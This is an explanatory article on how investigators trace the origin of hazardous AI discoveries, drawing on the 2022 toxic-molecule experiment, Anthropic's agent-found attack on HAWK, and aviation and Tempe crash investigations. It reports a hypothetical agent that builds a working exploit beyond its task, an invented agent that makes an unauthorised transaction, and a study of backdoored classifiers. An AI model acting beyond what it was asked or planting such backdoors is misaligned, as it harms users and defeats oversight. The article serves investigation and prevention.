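# How investigators trace the origin of a hazardous AI discovery

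## What does it mean to trace how an AI system reached a hazardous result?

A hazardous discovery is a result, reached by or with an AI system, that gives someone (or the system itself) a new way to cause serious harm. It might be the design of a toxin, an attack on a cipher or a route into a computer network that its owners thought was closed. Tracing such a discovery means working backwards from it to the events and conditions that produced it, in enough detail that other people can check the account. Investigators do this mostly to learn whether it will happen again and what would prevent it. Sometimes they also have to say who is responsible for the harm, which is a separate question.

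Tracing how an AI system reached a hazardous result is somewhat like investigating a plane crash, but without a blueprint. When an ordinary program goes wrong, an engineer can usually find the faulty lines of code because a person wrote them. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a research summary from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that this doesn't work for AI models because nobody programs them directly. They learn their own strategies during training, and those strategies come out of training "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

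### How a language model produces text

Most of the systems at issue run on a large language model. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units ("neurons") with connections between them. The strength of each connection is set by a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights.

Training sets the model's weights. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic task as predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey published in February 2026, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers run this task on billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months,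 on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, they refine the model, partly with further examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalizes it for bad ones. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as a test of whether a piece of code works.

After training, a model's weights stay the same until the developer updates it. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing an input, and they change from one input to the next. The weights remain on disk as evidence, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that activations vanish almost at once and operators rarely save them.

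The model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. Software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same request can therefore produce different text each time. Many recent models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer or act.

### How an agent turns text into actions

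A model on its own only outputs text. It becomes an agent when developers surround it with scaffolding, ordinary code that connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The scaffolding combines the instructions, the user's request and the history so far into one long input. The model writes some reasoning and then a command in an agreed format. The scaffolding detects the command, runs it and adds the result to the input, and the model continues from there. This loop can run for hundreds of steps, all recorded in a transcript, until the model writes that it has finished or a limit stops it.

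Because the model's text is executed directly, a badly chosen line can do real damage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to its user's computer that altered the system until the computer was unusable. The fault may also lie outside the model. For example, the paper notes that a programming agent may fail to fix a bug because its scaffolding didn't pass on all the error messages.

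### Four answers to one question

Suppose a company sells a program that converts documents, and an engineer asks an AI agent to make it faster. Overnight, the agent doubles the program's speed. It also writes a document that lets its sender run commands on any machine where the program opens it. The flaw that makes this possible has been in the product for years, thousands of customers use the product, and nobody asked the agent to look for the flaw. There are at least four good answers to the question of how this arose.

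In one account, based on the steps of the run, the discovery came from a chance crash and the agent's choice to investigate it. The agent was feeding the program unusually large files to find its slow parts, and at step 41 one of them caused a crash. The agent could have set that file aside and kept measuring, but it examined the crash, identified a memory error and wrote the dangerous document to confirm that an outsider could exploit the error.

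To find out why the model made that choice, investigators who hold the weights could look at the computation inside the network just after the crash. They might find a pattern of activations that appears whenever the model processes text about exploitable bugs, and find that the model returns to its timing work when they suppress it. Anthropic has run a small experiment of this type. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered "Austin", and the researchers found an internal representation of Texas that was active on the way to the answer. When they replaced it with the one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step. But that question was very short, and an agent's overnight transcript is vastly longer. The researchers wrote that even for prompts of only tens of words, they needed a few hours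 of human effort to understand the circuits and captured only a fraction of the computation.

Another possible answer lies in the model's training. The developer may have rewarded it, over many exercises, for turning crashes into working demonstrations of a flaw. Training can affect a model in ways that few people would think to check and that can't be seen in the request. Ku and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in written text. The effects of training can surprise developers too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company's best guess at the cause was a combination of several training changes, each of which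 had looked beneficial by itself.

Investigators can also trace the result to the company that ran the agent. It gave the agent a whole night, a full set of debugging tools and no instruction about what to do with a security flaw, and nobody read the transcript until morning. The trace can extend further, to the market. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) argue in *Machine behaviour* that which machine behaviours spread depends on the success of the institutions that build and use AI, since developers copy what works. If customers pay for agents that finish long jobs unattended, developers will train agents to do that.

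These answers can all be correct at once. Rahwan and colleagues took their framework from the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who asked what mechanism produces an animal's behaviour, how the individual developed it, what function it serves and how it evolved. A bird sings as it does because it learned the song and also because of its species' history, and a full explanation needs both. Ku and colleagues instead use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: the problem a system solves, the method it uses and the physical machinery that carries it out. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors (training, standing instructions, scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information at hand) and cognitive errors by the agent. They have no separate category for the organisation, although the aviation scheme that partly inspired their categories does. That seems an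 important omission for a hazardous discovery, because a rule about what to do with security flaws may be the easiest thing to change.

In practice, different parties tend to hold the four answers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an invented case in which a financial firm's agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm has the logs, prompts and tool-use records, and it can replay the components it controls, but it cannot inspect the model it rents. The model's provider can check whether someone poisoned the training data. A regulator who sees only inputs and outputs has to infer the cause, with much less confidence. All three may report honestly on the same event and still reach different conclusions.

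### What counts as a cause

Each of these accounts uses the word "because", and investigators need a definition of it that they can test. The usual definition is counterfactual, meaning that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001, revised 2024) traces the idea to a 1748 remark by David Hume and credits its modern form to the philosopher David Lewis in 1973. Under Lewis's condition, for two distinct events *c* and *e* that both occurred, *e* causally depends on *c* if and only if *e* would not have occurred had *c* not occurred.

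This test is too strict for agents because their behavior involves chance. Without the crash at step 41, the agent might still have found the flaw by another route. Lewis later gave a version for such cases, in which *e* depends on *c* if, had *c* not occurred, the chance of *e* would have been much less than it actually was. Suppose the engineers restart the agent from step 41 a hundred times with the crash and a hundred times without it. If the dangerous document appears in 60 runs of the first batch and 3 of the second, the crash raised the chance from about 0.03 to about 0.60, and it counts as a cause. If the figures were 60 and 58, the crash would not count, even though it was part of the path to the actual discovery. Philosophers call this weakness pre-emption, where a second cause would have produced the same result without the first.

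Lewis imagined the alternative by holding the past fixed up to the moment in question, making one small change and letting events unfold from there. In the encyclopedia's example, if Gretta had not cracked her egg at eight o'clock, she would not have eaten it for breakfast, but the evening before would have been the same. An engineer who rewinds an agent to a saved point and changes one item follows the same rule.

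Absences can also be causes. Plants can die because a gardener failed to water them, and Lewis eventually widened his theory to allow for such causes. Organisational causes are often absences, such as an instruction that nobody wrote or a transcript that nobody read.

The definition is the same at every level, but it is much harder to apply at some levels than at others. Restarting a run is fairly easy. Changing an activation requires access to the model's weights. Removing a batch of training examples and retraining the model could mean repeating much of a process that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system, so researchers usually estimate the effect instead. At the level of the company, no one can rerun events with a decision changed.

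The test also counts many things as causes, including the engineer's request and the mistake of whoever wrote the faulty code years earlier. Most of what an investigation finds will be contributing factors, conditions that helped cause the event but weren't sufficient for it. Which of them belong in the findings depends on what the findings are for. Ezell and colleagues recommend classifying a factor in whatever way best helps people find a remedy, which is sensible if the aim is prevention, though a court would want something different.

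### Explaining and blaming

The discovery would not have happened without the engineer's request, yet few people would blame the engineer. Blame also requires that someone failed to meet a duty, and usually that they acted knowingly or carelessly. Someone can also be at fault without causing the result. If the company had a rule that someone must review overnight runs by nine, and nobody did, that is a fault, but it did not contribute to the document, which the agent had finished hours earlier.

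*Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019) lists technical and legal questions together for investigators to answer: what sequence of events and conditions led to a failure, where it took place, whether anyone could have prevented it, whether it was malicious and which party was responsible. Baggili and Behzadan's slides for the 2020 SafeAI workshop, under the heading "The need for autopsy", separate technical analysis, for debugging and prevention, from legal analysis, for liability, responsibility and crime. These purposes require different standards of proof. Engineers may act on a likely explanation, but US courts deciding whether to admit expert evidence ask whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is, whether it has passed peer review and whether the relevant scientists accept it. Few methods of explaining an AI model's behaviour had a known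 error rate when Baggili and Behzadan wrote, and they named the difficulty of explaining complex models as the first challenge for their proposed discipline.

"Attribution" can mean identifying a cause or assigning blame. When researchers attribute an output to a step, a component or a set of training examples, they are making a causal claim, which does not by itself imply that anyone did wrong.

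### Where AI forensics came from

"AI forensics" can mean either using AI in forensic work or investigating AI systems themselves. Baggili and Behzadan, both then at the University of New Haven, used the term in the second sense when they named the field. They argued that AI safety research concentrated on preventing failures, but that some failures were inevitable. They proposed looking for evidence in the training process and its data, the hardware and software that host the system, the application around the model, and the model itself. They also expected criminals to plant decoys and false evidence.

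They were mainly concerned with well-meant systems that go wrong. In *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) considered systems that were "malicious by design", and asked how to establish whether such a system caused a confirmed incident, and why. As a test, they imagined a delivery drone whose camera software sorts images into categories, one of which makes the drone drop its parcel. They trained 30 clean networks, 30 in which an attacker's images replaced the legitimate examples of that category, and 30 in which the attacker's images were added to the legitimate ones. Overall error was the same in all three groups. Replacement was easy to detect because the error on legitimate "drop" images rose from 40% to 99%. When the attacker's images were added instead, that error was only 42%, so the tampered networks seemed normal. Yet images resembling the attacker's triggered a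 drop 57% of the time in those networks, compared with 1% in clean ones. An investigator would discover this only by testing the right images, and couldn't identify those images from the error rates.

Neither paper quite fits the agent that found a flaw while speeding up a program, because no one had tampered with the agent and in a sense it did not fail. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) make a related objection to the 2019 definition, which covers only "failures in AI enabled systems" and so leaves out an AI that worked properly as the tool of a crime. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that the early scheme predates today's large general-purpose models and barely covers the action records of agents. In their judgement, the field has since fragmented into separate studies that each cover one type of system or assume one degree of access without saying so.

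In a November 2026 paper, Staeves and colleagues responded with a list of the traces an AI system leaves over its life, including risk assessments, audit results, data purchases, saved training checkpoints and the code around the finished model. They deliberately left the stages of the system's life unordered so that investigators would search all of them, wherever the problem seems to have begun. They found that many of the traces have no established method of analysis.

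## How did known hazardous discoveries made with AI come about?

The people behind two hazardous discoveries have published accounts of how they made them. In 2022 a small American company described how its drug-design software produced tens of thousands of candidate poisons in a few hours. In July 2026 Anthropic described how its model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. In both cases the researchers were looking for a hazard and nobody was harmed, so neither was an incident like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Each account leaves out a good deal, even though these circumstances should make both cases easy to reconstruct.

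### The toxic molecules of 2022

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, of Raleigh, North Carolina, uses machine learning to look for new medicines. Its program MegaSyn proposes molecules, and other models predict how each one would behave in the body. Those predictions guide the search. A molecule normally gains points for predicted activity on the intended target and loses points for predicted toxicity.

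Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, then invited the company to speak at a conference it holds every two years on science that might affect the weapons treaties. The talk was to cover how someone could misuse AI for drug discovery. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins wrote in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that the company had never considered this before, even though it had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins. To prepare the talk, the team changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity and steered the search towards compounds like the nerve agent VX, of which 6 to 10 milligrams can kill a person.

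In less than six hours, on the company's own server, the program generated 40,000 molecules that scored within the range the team had set. They included VX and many other known chemical weapons, which the team identified by comparing structures with public databases. The program also generated new molecules that the models predicted to be more toxic than known agents. This surprised the team because the training data did not include the known agents.

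The molecules' toxicity was only predicted, as nobody synthesised or tested any of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of drug-design methods, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a program, but left open whether the particular structures are toxic. The reappearance of VX is some evidence that the search was finding dangerous molecules, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the team had steered the search towards them. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objected that the fear was misplaced, calling AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" given how many chemical weapons people already have.

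Few steps led to the result. The change in scoring looks like the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have changed the outcome, because with the penalty restored the program avoids toxic molecules again. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* accordingly describes "little more than a change in sign". But the researchers made at least two other choices that affected the result. They directed the search toward nerve agents, and they set the threshold a molecule had to pass, which determined how many passed. To separate the effects of these choices, an investigator would need runs that each include only one of the changes.

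Such runs would require the code, the settings and the scoring models. Anyone who had those could repeat the experiment, so the authors withheld the details from readers and showed them only to the journal's reviewers. In a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that Spiez approved the text before submission, and that the editor and reviewers cut more details after the authors had censored themselves. There were good reasons for this secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from checking the experiment, even though they can learn its design.

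The article also says little about the decision to run the program. Its summary reads "A thought experiment evolved into a computational proof", but someone chose to run the search even though a talk about the possibility would have satisfied the invitation. An investigator trying to prevent a repeat might care more about that decision than about the scoring.

### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or a website is genuine. A large quantum computer could forge most of the signatures in use today, so in 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for new schemes. HAWK was one of nine schemes still under consideration in May 2026.

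HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a high-dimensional space. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that the scheme starts from a highly structured lattice and hides it through a transformation. An attacker who sees only the disguised lattice has to work out how it corresponds to the original. The best known methods take exponentially longer as the dimension grows. In 2025 two Dutch cryptographers, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, proved that an attacker who knew an additional symmetry of the lattice could work in about half the dimension. They had not found such a symmetry, and said their result did not affect HAWK at the time.

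Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos found a cryptographic attack. Several agents worked side by side in an isolated computing environment, with mathematical software and a collection of published papers. They began with a long literature review, then moved on to mathematical reasoning and computer experiments. Two agents then took up the idea behind the attack. The first rejected it as infeasible, but the second continued and found a way to make it work. After exchanging messages, both agreed that it worked. The agents then wrote a program to test the attack from beginning to end. The process took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage.

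*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) gives the mathematics of the attack. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, the attack reduces the dimension of the hardest subproblem from 452 to 257. By a standard rule of thumb, solving one such subproblem takes 2 to the power of 0.292 times the dimension operations, so the exponent falls from 132 to 75. Using a more detailed count that includes all the repetitions, Straznickas and Weis estimate that the attack takes at most 2¹⁰⁸ operations, compared with the designers' estimate of 2¹⁵⁰. Anthropic's summary, that the attack cuts HAWK's key strength in half, better fits Straznickas and Weis's less cautious estimate of about 2⁸¹.

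Even 2⁸¹ operations is an enormous number, and nobody has broken HAWK-512 in practice. The demonstration used HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had provided as a target. The expected number of operations for HAWK-256 fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, and the program recovered working secret keys for two public keys within a few hours on one server. HAWK's reference software accepted signatures made with the recovered keys.

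Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, as a notice on NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page confirms. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they did so because they had confirmed the attack and the straightforward repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would have made the scheme uncompetitive. Efficiency was HAWK's main attraction, and co-designer Léo Ducas told Leiden University that in pursuing it the team "went one step too far". That choice contributed to the withdrawal, since a scheme with more security margin might have survived the same attack.

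### Who contributed what

One Anthropic researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, worked with the agents on HAWK. Anthropic describes the human input as project management, such as advice on how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use. Straznickas and Weis describe most of the mathematical discoveries as "AI-assisted" and say they mainly directed, organised and verified the work. These descriptions are compatible, but "AI-assisted" could cover quite different divisions of labour. Only the transcripts would show which one applied, and Anthropic has not released them with its account of HAWK.

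Anthropic released more about a second result, announced the same day, than it did about HAWK. This was a faster attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, weakened to seven of its usual ten rounds of scrambling. Anthropic printed the researcher's main prompts, typing errors included, and the model's chain of thought from the session in which the central idea appeared. The first runs had ended with Claude declaring the problem too hard. Later it kept looking for simple attacks, and the next morning it proposed switching to a different cipher. The researcher's messages supplied no mathematics and insisted each time on new, publishable research. This insistence probably helped cause the discovery, because the model had stopped trying without it. The researcher on HAWK may have given similar pushes or none, since "occasional human guidance" could describe either.

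Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, complains that AI companies make research sound like the product of a single prompt. His own attempt to implement another attack with AI models took perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours. The complaint is only partly fair to Anthropic, which published several prompts for AES and called the HAWK run semi-autonomous, but it does point to the repeated prompting that a short account is most likely to leave out.

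Earlier researchers also contributed a great deal. Saarinen notes that the HAWK team already knew most of the ingredients of the attack. Van Gent thinks, in hindsight, that only one modest step was missing, and Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Straznickas and Weis thank the team for helping them credit parts of the attack properly, "something AI-assisted work makes more difficult". A model that has learned from a large share of the literature may reproduce an idea without any reference to its source, whereas a person who borrows an idea can often remember where it came from.

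"One modest step" is also a judgement made after the step was known. Hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more predictable once it has happened, would make the gap look smaller than it did at the time. In May 2026, before the attack, NIST wrote that existing techniques of this kind did not appear to apply to the number systems HAWK uses, but asked in the same report for more analysis of the security problem in those systems. So the experts had identified where to look, but there is little sign that they thought an attack was close.

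Leiden University adds that a human reached similar results later that week, so Mythos may have pre-empted a human discovery. If the person worked independently, HAWK might have been broken at almost the same time without Mythos. The case for pre-emption is weaker if they already knew that an attack existed, because knowing that a problem has a solution makes it easier to solve. Ducas makes much the same point about the last step of any attack, which is often easier "because you know where you want to go".

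The two discoveries need different kinds of investigation. In 2022 people chose a harmful goal, and the program pursued it by its ordinary method. An investigator would mostly need to explain the human decisions, and would probably learn more from interviews than from the server's logs. With HAWK, the goal explains very little, since cryptographers had been trying to break the scheme for years. An investigator would want to know why one agent gave up on the idea and the other did not, and whether the attack would still have appeared if only the first had been running. Answering the second question would take repeated runs from that point, but Anthropic describes a single successful search.

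### The logic of a result and the history of finding it

Straznickas and Weis present the attack in three steps: constructing a second lattice from the public key, finding its shortest vectors, and using one of them to compute a working secret key. Each step follows from the one before, and a reader can check them all without knowing who thought of them or when. The argument does not depend on the agent that rejected the idea, and the paper's main text does not mention that agent. Philosophers of science, following Hans Reichenbach in the 1930s, distinguish the context of justification, which concerns whether a result is right, from the context of discovery, which concerns how someone reached it.

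The difference is easy to miss because a proof reads like a story, with a beginning, a middle and an end. According to the paper, for instance, the earlier attacks of this family all used one particular symmetry of HAWK's number system, and the new one uses another. The paper would read the same whether the agents surveyed the field, noticed the unused symmetry and tried it, or came across it in an experiment and found out afterwards that nobody had used it.

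Human discoveries have the same problem. In 2022, an attack that ran on a laptop in about an hour broke a NIST candidate based on SIDH, a method for agreeing on secret keys. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that Thomas Decru, one of the two mathematicians responsible, had been trying to extend SIDH. He failed, but realised that his approach might work as an attack. He and his colleague Wouter Castryck then stumbled on a theorem from 1997 that applied almost immediately, and they had the attack in a day or two. A proof can start from the theorem and leave out the failed project, even though Decru might never have looked for the theorem without that project.

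A discovery can have a convincing history and still be wrong. On 25 June 2026, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described a far faster attack on HAWK than the one Anthropic later published, provided that four unproven assumptions held. Within ten days, Saarinen had used AI models to implement much of the attack. This implementation succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at a very small size and in none of 51 at double that size. Fifty-one trials are too few to prove much by themselves, but a quantity tied to the odds of success had grown about 360-fold between the two sizes, and Saarinen traced the problem to the fourth assumption. Cong Ling, one of the paper's authors, later acknowledged that an assumption had failed.

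Investigators have to establish separately whether a hazardous discovery works and how it came about, and the effort needed for each varies a great deal. Checking the HAWK attack was fairly easy because the program either produces a working key or it doesn't. The AES attack requires far too much computation to run in full, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. The toxic molecules have the simplest history of the three, but confirming that they are toxic would mean making and testing them, which nobody should do.

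Accounts written afterwards tend to omit dead ends, because the author knows the result and tends to keep the events that led to it. Yet dead ends are the best evidence of how easily the search could have failed. Anthropic's account of HAWK includes one, the first agent's rejection, but 60 hours of work by several agents must have produced many more. Straznickas and Weis report some directions that produced no result, including an attempt to halve the difficulty again, but they present these as open mathematical questions and don't say when anyone tried them or how long it took.

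People can also merge separate histories when they repeat them. On his blog, the programmer Willison (2026) quoted the researcher's prompts about AES and then gave the model's total working time as 60 hours. That was the time for HAWK, while the AES search took about a week. A reader could easily conclude that the AES prompts had produced the HAWK attack.

Publication dates cause similar confusion. Anthropic shared its attack with HAWK's designers in June, so Mythos may have finished its search before the paper on the failed human attack appeared. Saarinen's timeline puts the human attack in June and Anthropic's in late July, which might suggest that Mythos built on the human work.

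Whether a search gets a written history also depends on its success. Anthropic calls the HAWK and AES results the strongest attacks it has found so far, and says it has since examined other ciphers, with smaller gains on several. The $100,000 is the cost of one successful search. To estimate the cost of the next such discovery, an investigator would also need to know how many searches failed and what Anthropic spent on them.

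## How do other high-risk industries explain an accident?

Plane crash investigators face much the same difficulty as people reconstructing the attack on HAWK. Both know the ending and are tempted to read it into everything that came before. Aviation investigators have had decades to develop habits that guard against this. Hospitals began borrowing those habits in the late 1990s and have found them hard to copy.

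### How an aviation investigation proceeds

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the basic rules for investigating aircraft accidents in Annex 13 to the treaty that founded it. Rule 3.1, which SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) reproduces, makes preventing accidents the sole objective and adds, "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". Courts can still pursue blame, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires them to do so separately from the investigation. This separation helps because pilots and engineers are more willing to describe their own mistakes if nobody will punish them for it.

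In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates aviation accidents. Investigators first secure the evidence. They guard the wreckage, because moving it can destroy marks that show how it broke, and send the flight data recorder and cockpit voice recorder to headquarters. They then divide into groups by speciality, collect maintenance records and flight logs, and conduct interviews. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*, a major investigation can involve more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen organisations.

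The parties to an NTSB investigation usually include the airline and the manufacturer, which know the equipment best but also have the most to lose. The NTSB therefore lets the parties help establish the facts and check the factual reports for accuracy, but keeps them out of the analysis, as it explains in *The Party System*. They may submit proposed findings, which go into a public file.

Investigators then build a timeline. Recorders, radar and radio each run on their own clock, so investigators line them up using events that appear in more than one recording, such as a radio call. They test each hypothesis against the timeline and the wreckage, and much of this work consists of ruling explanations out. If an engine stopped before impact, for example, its recorded speed should fall beforehand, and its blades should show little of the damage that spinning blades suffer when they hit the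 ground.

At the end of an investigation, the NTSB's five members vote on the probable cause and on safety recommendations (NTSB, 2024). The published report also lists findings, the conclusions the evidence supports, including which factors did not contribute to the accident. The recommendations name the organisation that should act, but the NTSB can't order anyone to adopt them, as Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* points out.

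### The 2018 crash in Tempe

The NTSB uses the same method to investigate road crashes, including one in 2018 in which software was driving. On the evening of 18 March, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), relies largely on a log of what the software had detected. Uber supplied the log, and investigators checked its record of the car's movement against Volvo's own recorders.

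The software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labeled each object and predicted where it would go.

| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
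| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so and registered an emergency, but it did not brake. One second later it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The impact speed was 39 mph.

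Most of the behavior in the log followed from choices that Uber's engineers had made. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. Without those positions it could not measure the object's direction, so it treated the object as stationary or gave it the usual goal for its label, such as driving along a lane. It detected the woman for more than five seconds while she walked across the road but never combined her positions into a path. The engineers also had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

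Uber had also deliberately built in the one-second delay, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent the collision after the delay, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands.

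The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The investigators explained the consequences of the wrong label much better than they explained why the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. At one point the NTSB attributes the error to the missing crosswalk. Elsewhere it says the software could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not predict that they would cross.

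They then asked what would have prevented the crash. Volvo simulated how its braking system, which had been disabled, would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's walk. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with software from six months later, which recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact, and the car stopped in time. Each company was testing its own product, and Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, recreated the situation on a closed course with a moving dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

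To assess whether the operator had time to react, police measured the road's friction and found that the car could have stopped in 2.1 seconds. An officer with a bicycle, in similar dark clothes, was visible from 637 feet. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. This estimate allowed for the possibility that a careful driver would not have seen the woman as soon as the radar detected her, because the car was then leaving a curve and drivers in curves don't usually look that far to the side.

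This operator was inattentive. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her bag and that she had been using the car's tablet. But the tablet's log showed no interaction for the last 19 minutes, and a streaming company's records showed her account playing a television programme throughout the trip. The car's internal video showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving.

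The NTSB also found problems at Uber and in Arizona's oversight. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, partly so that it could run more cars. It filmed operators but rarely reviewed the footage, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule in the preceding year. It had no safety division. Operators routinely met pedestrians crossing in the middle of a block and were trained to expect them, but the software's design did not account for them. People also get worse at monitoring a machine the more reliably it works, an effect called automation complacency, and this operator had completed the route 73 times. Arizona had no process for reviewing companies' safety plans before testing.

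Twenty months after the Tempe crash, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and protection against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's weak supervision. Yet 11 of the 19 findings concern Uber's software, decisions or oversight. The counterfactual test doesn't justify putting the operator first, because the crash would probably also have been prevented if Volvo's braking had been on. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a review of the NTSB's aviation work, recommended that the agency adopt a broader statement of causation, and the Tempe case supports that recommendation.

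### Models of accident causation

The causes an investigator finds depend partly on what they think an accident is. The oldest view treats it as a chain of events, in which each event causes the next and removing any link would have prevented the accident. Investigators often follow the chain by asking "why?" five times, a technique from Toyota that health organisations, including the WHO, have promoted. *The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) shows how much this technique can miss, using the example of a patient who receives someone else's medicine. One team traces the error from an unchecked wristband to a missing wristband, a broken printer, a label jam and finally bad product design. Another team starts from two patients with similar names in one room and arrives at a norovirus outbreak among the nurses and a culture of just getting the job done.

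Both chains are correct. A fuller diagram of the same error contained more than 75 causes on 30 pathways, so a single "root cause" would be less than 3% of what a hospital could act on. Card also rejects the assumption that the most distant cause is the best one to fix. A device that makes it impossible to give medicine without scanning the wristband would do more to prevent the error than a better printer. In Tempe, asking "why" five times could lead from the phone to the missing second operator, or from the late braking to a rule about discarded positions, depending on the first answer.

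In the 1990s the psychologist James Reason popularised a model that pictures safety measures as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by the people on the spot, and others are latent conditions, such as bad design or understaffing, that may have existed for years. Investigators using the model look for each defence that should have stopped the accident. In Tempe the slices would include the software, Volvo's braking, the operator, the second operator and the video reviews, and Uber had removed two of them. *Root Cause Analysis*, a primer from a US health agency, warns that labelling one or two holes as "causes" can obscure how the layers relate. But the model can suggest that the slices are independent, when in practice one decision may weaken several. For example, moving to a single operator removed one defence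 and gave the remaining operator more to do.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, proposed the AcciMap in 1997. It is a diagram with rows for government, regulators, the company, managers and staff, and a bottom row for physical events. The investigator places each decision or condition in its row and draws arrows to what it influenced. Rasmussen thought that cost and workload push people at every level towards the edge of safe practice, usually through decisions that seem reasonable to those making them. An AcciMap of the Uber crash in Tempe would show the company's wish to run more cars and Arizona's light rules as prominently as the safety driver's phone use. The arrows don't show how strong each influence was, so two analysts can draw quite different maps.

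Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, went further by dropping the assumption that something must have failed. Her 2004 paper, *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, introduced STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. A system has constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and controllers (people, software or organisations) that enforce them. Each controller acts on a process model, its picture of the system's current state, which feedback keeps up to date. A loss occurs when interactions between the parts break a constraint, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

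Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that software usually causes harm by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe, rather than by wearing out like a valve. Uber's one-second pause fits this description well.

### The steps of CAST

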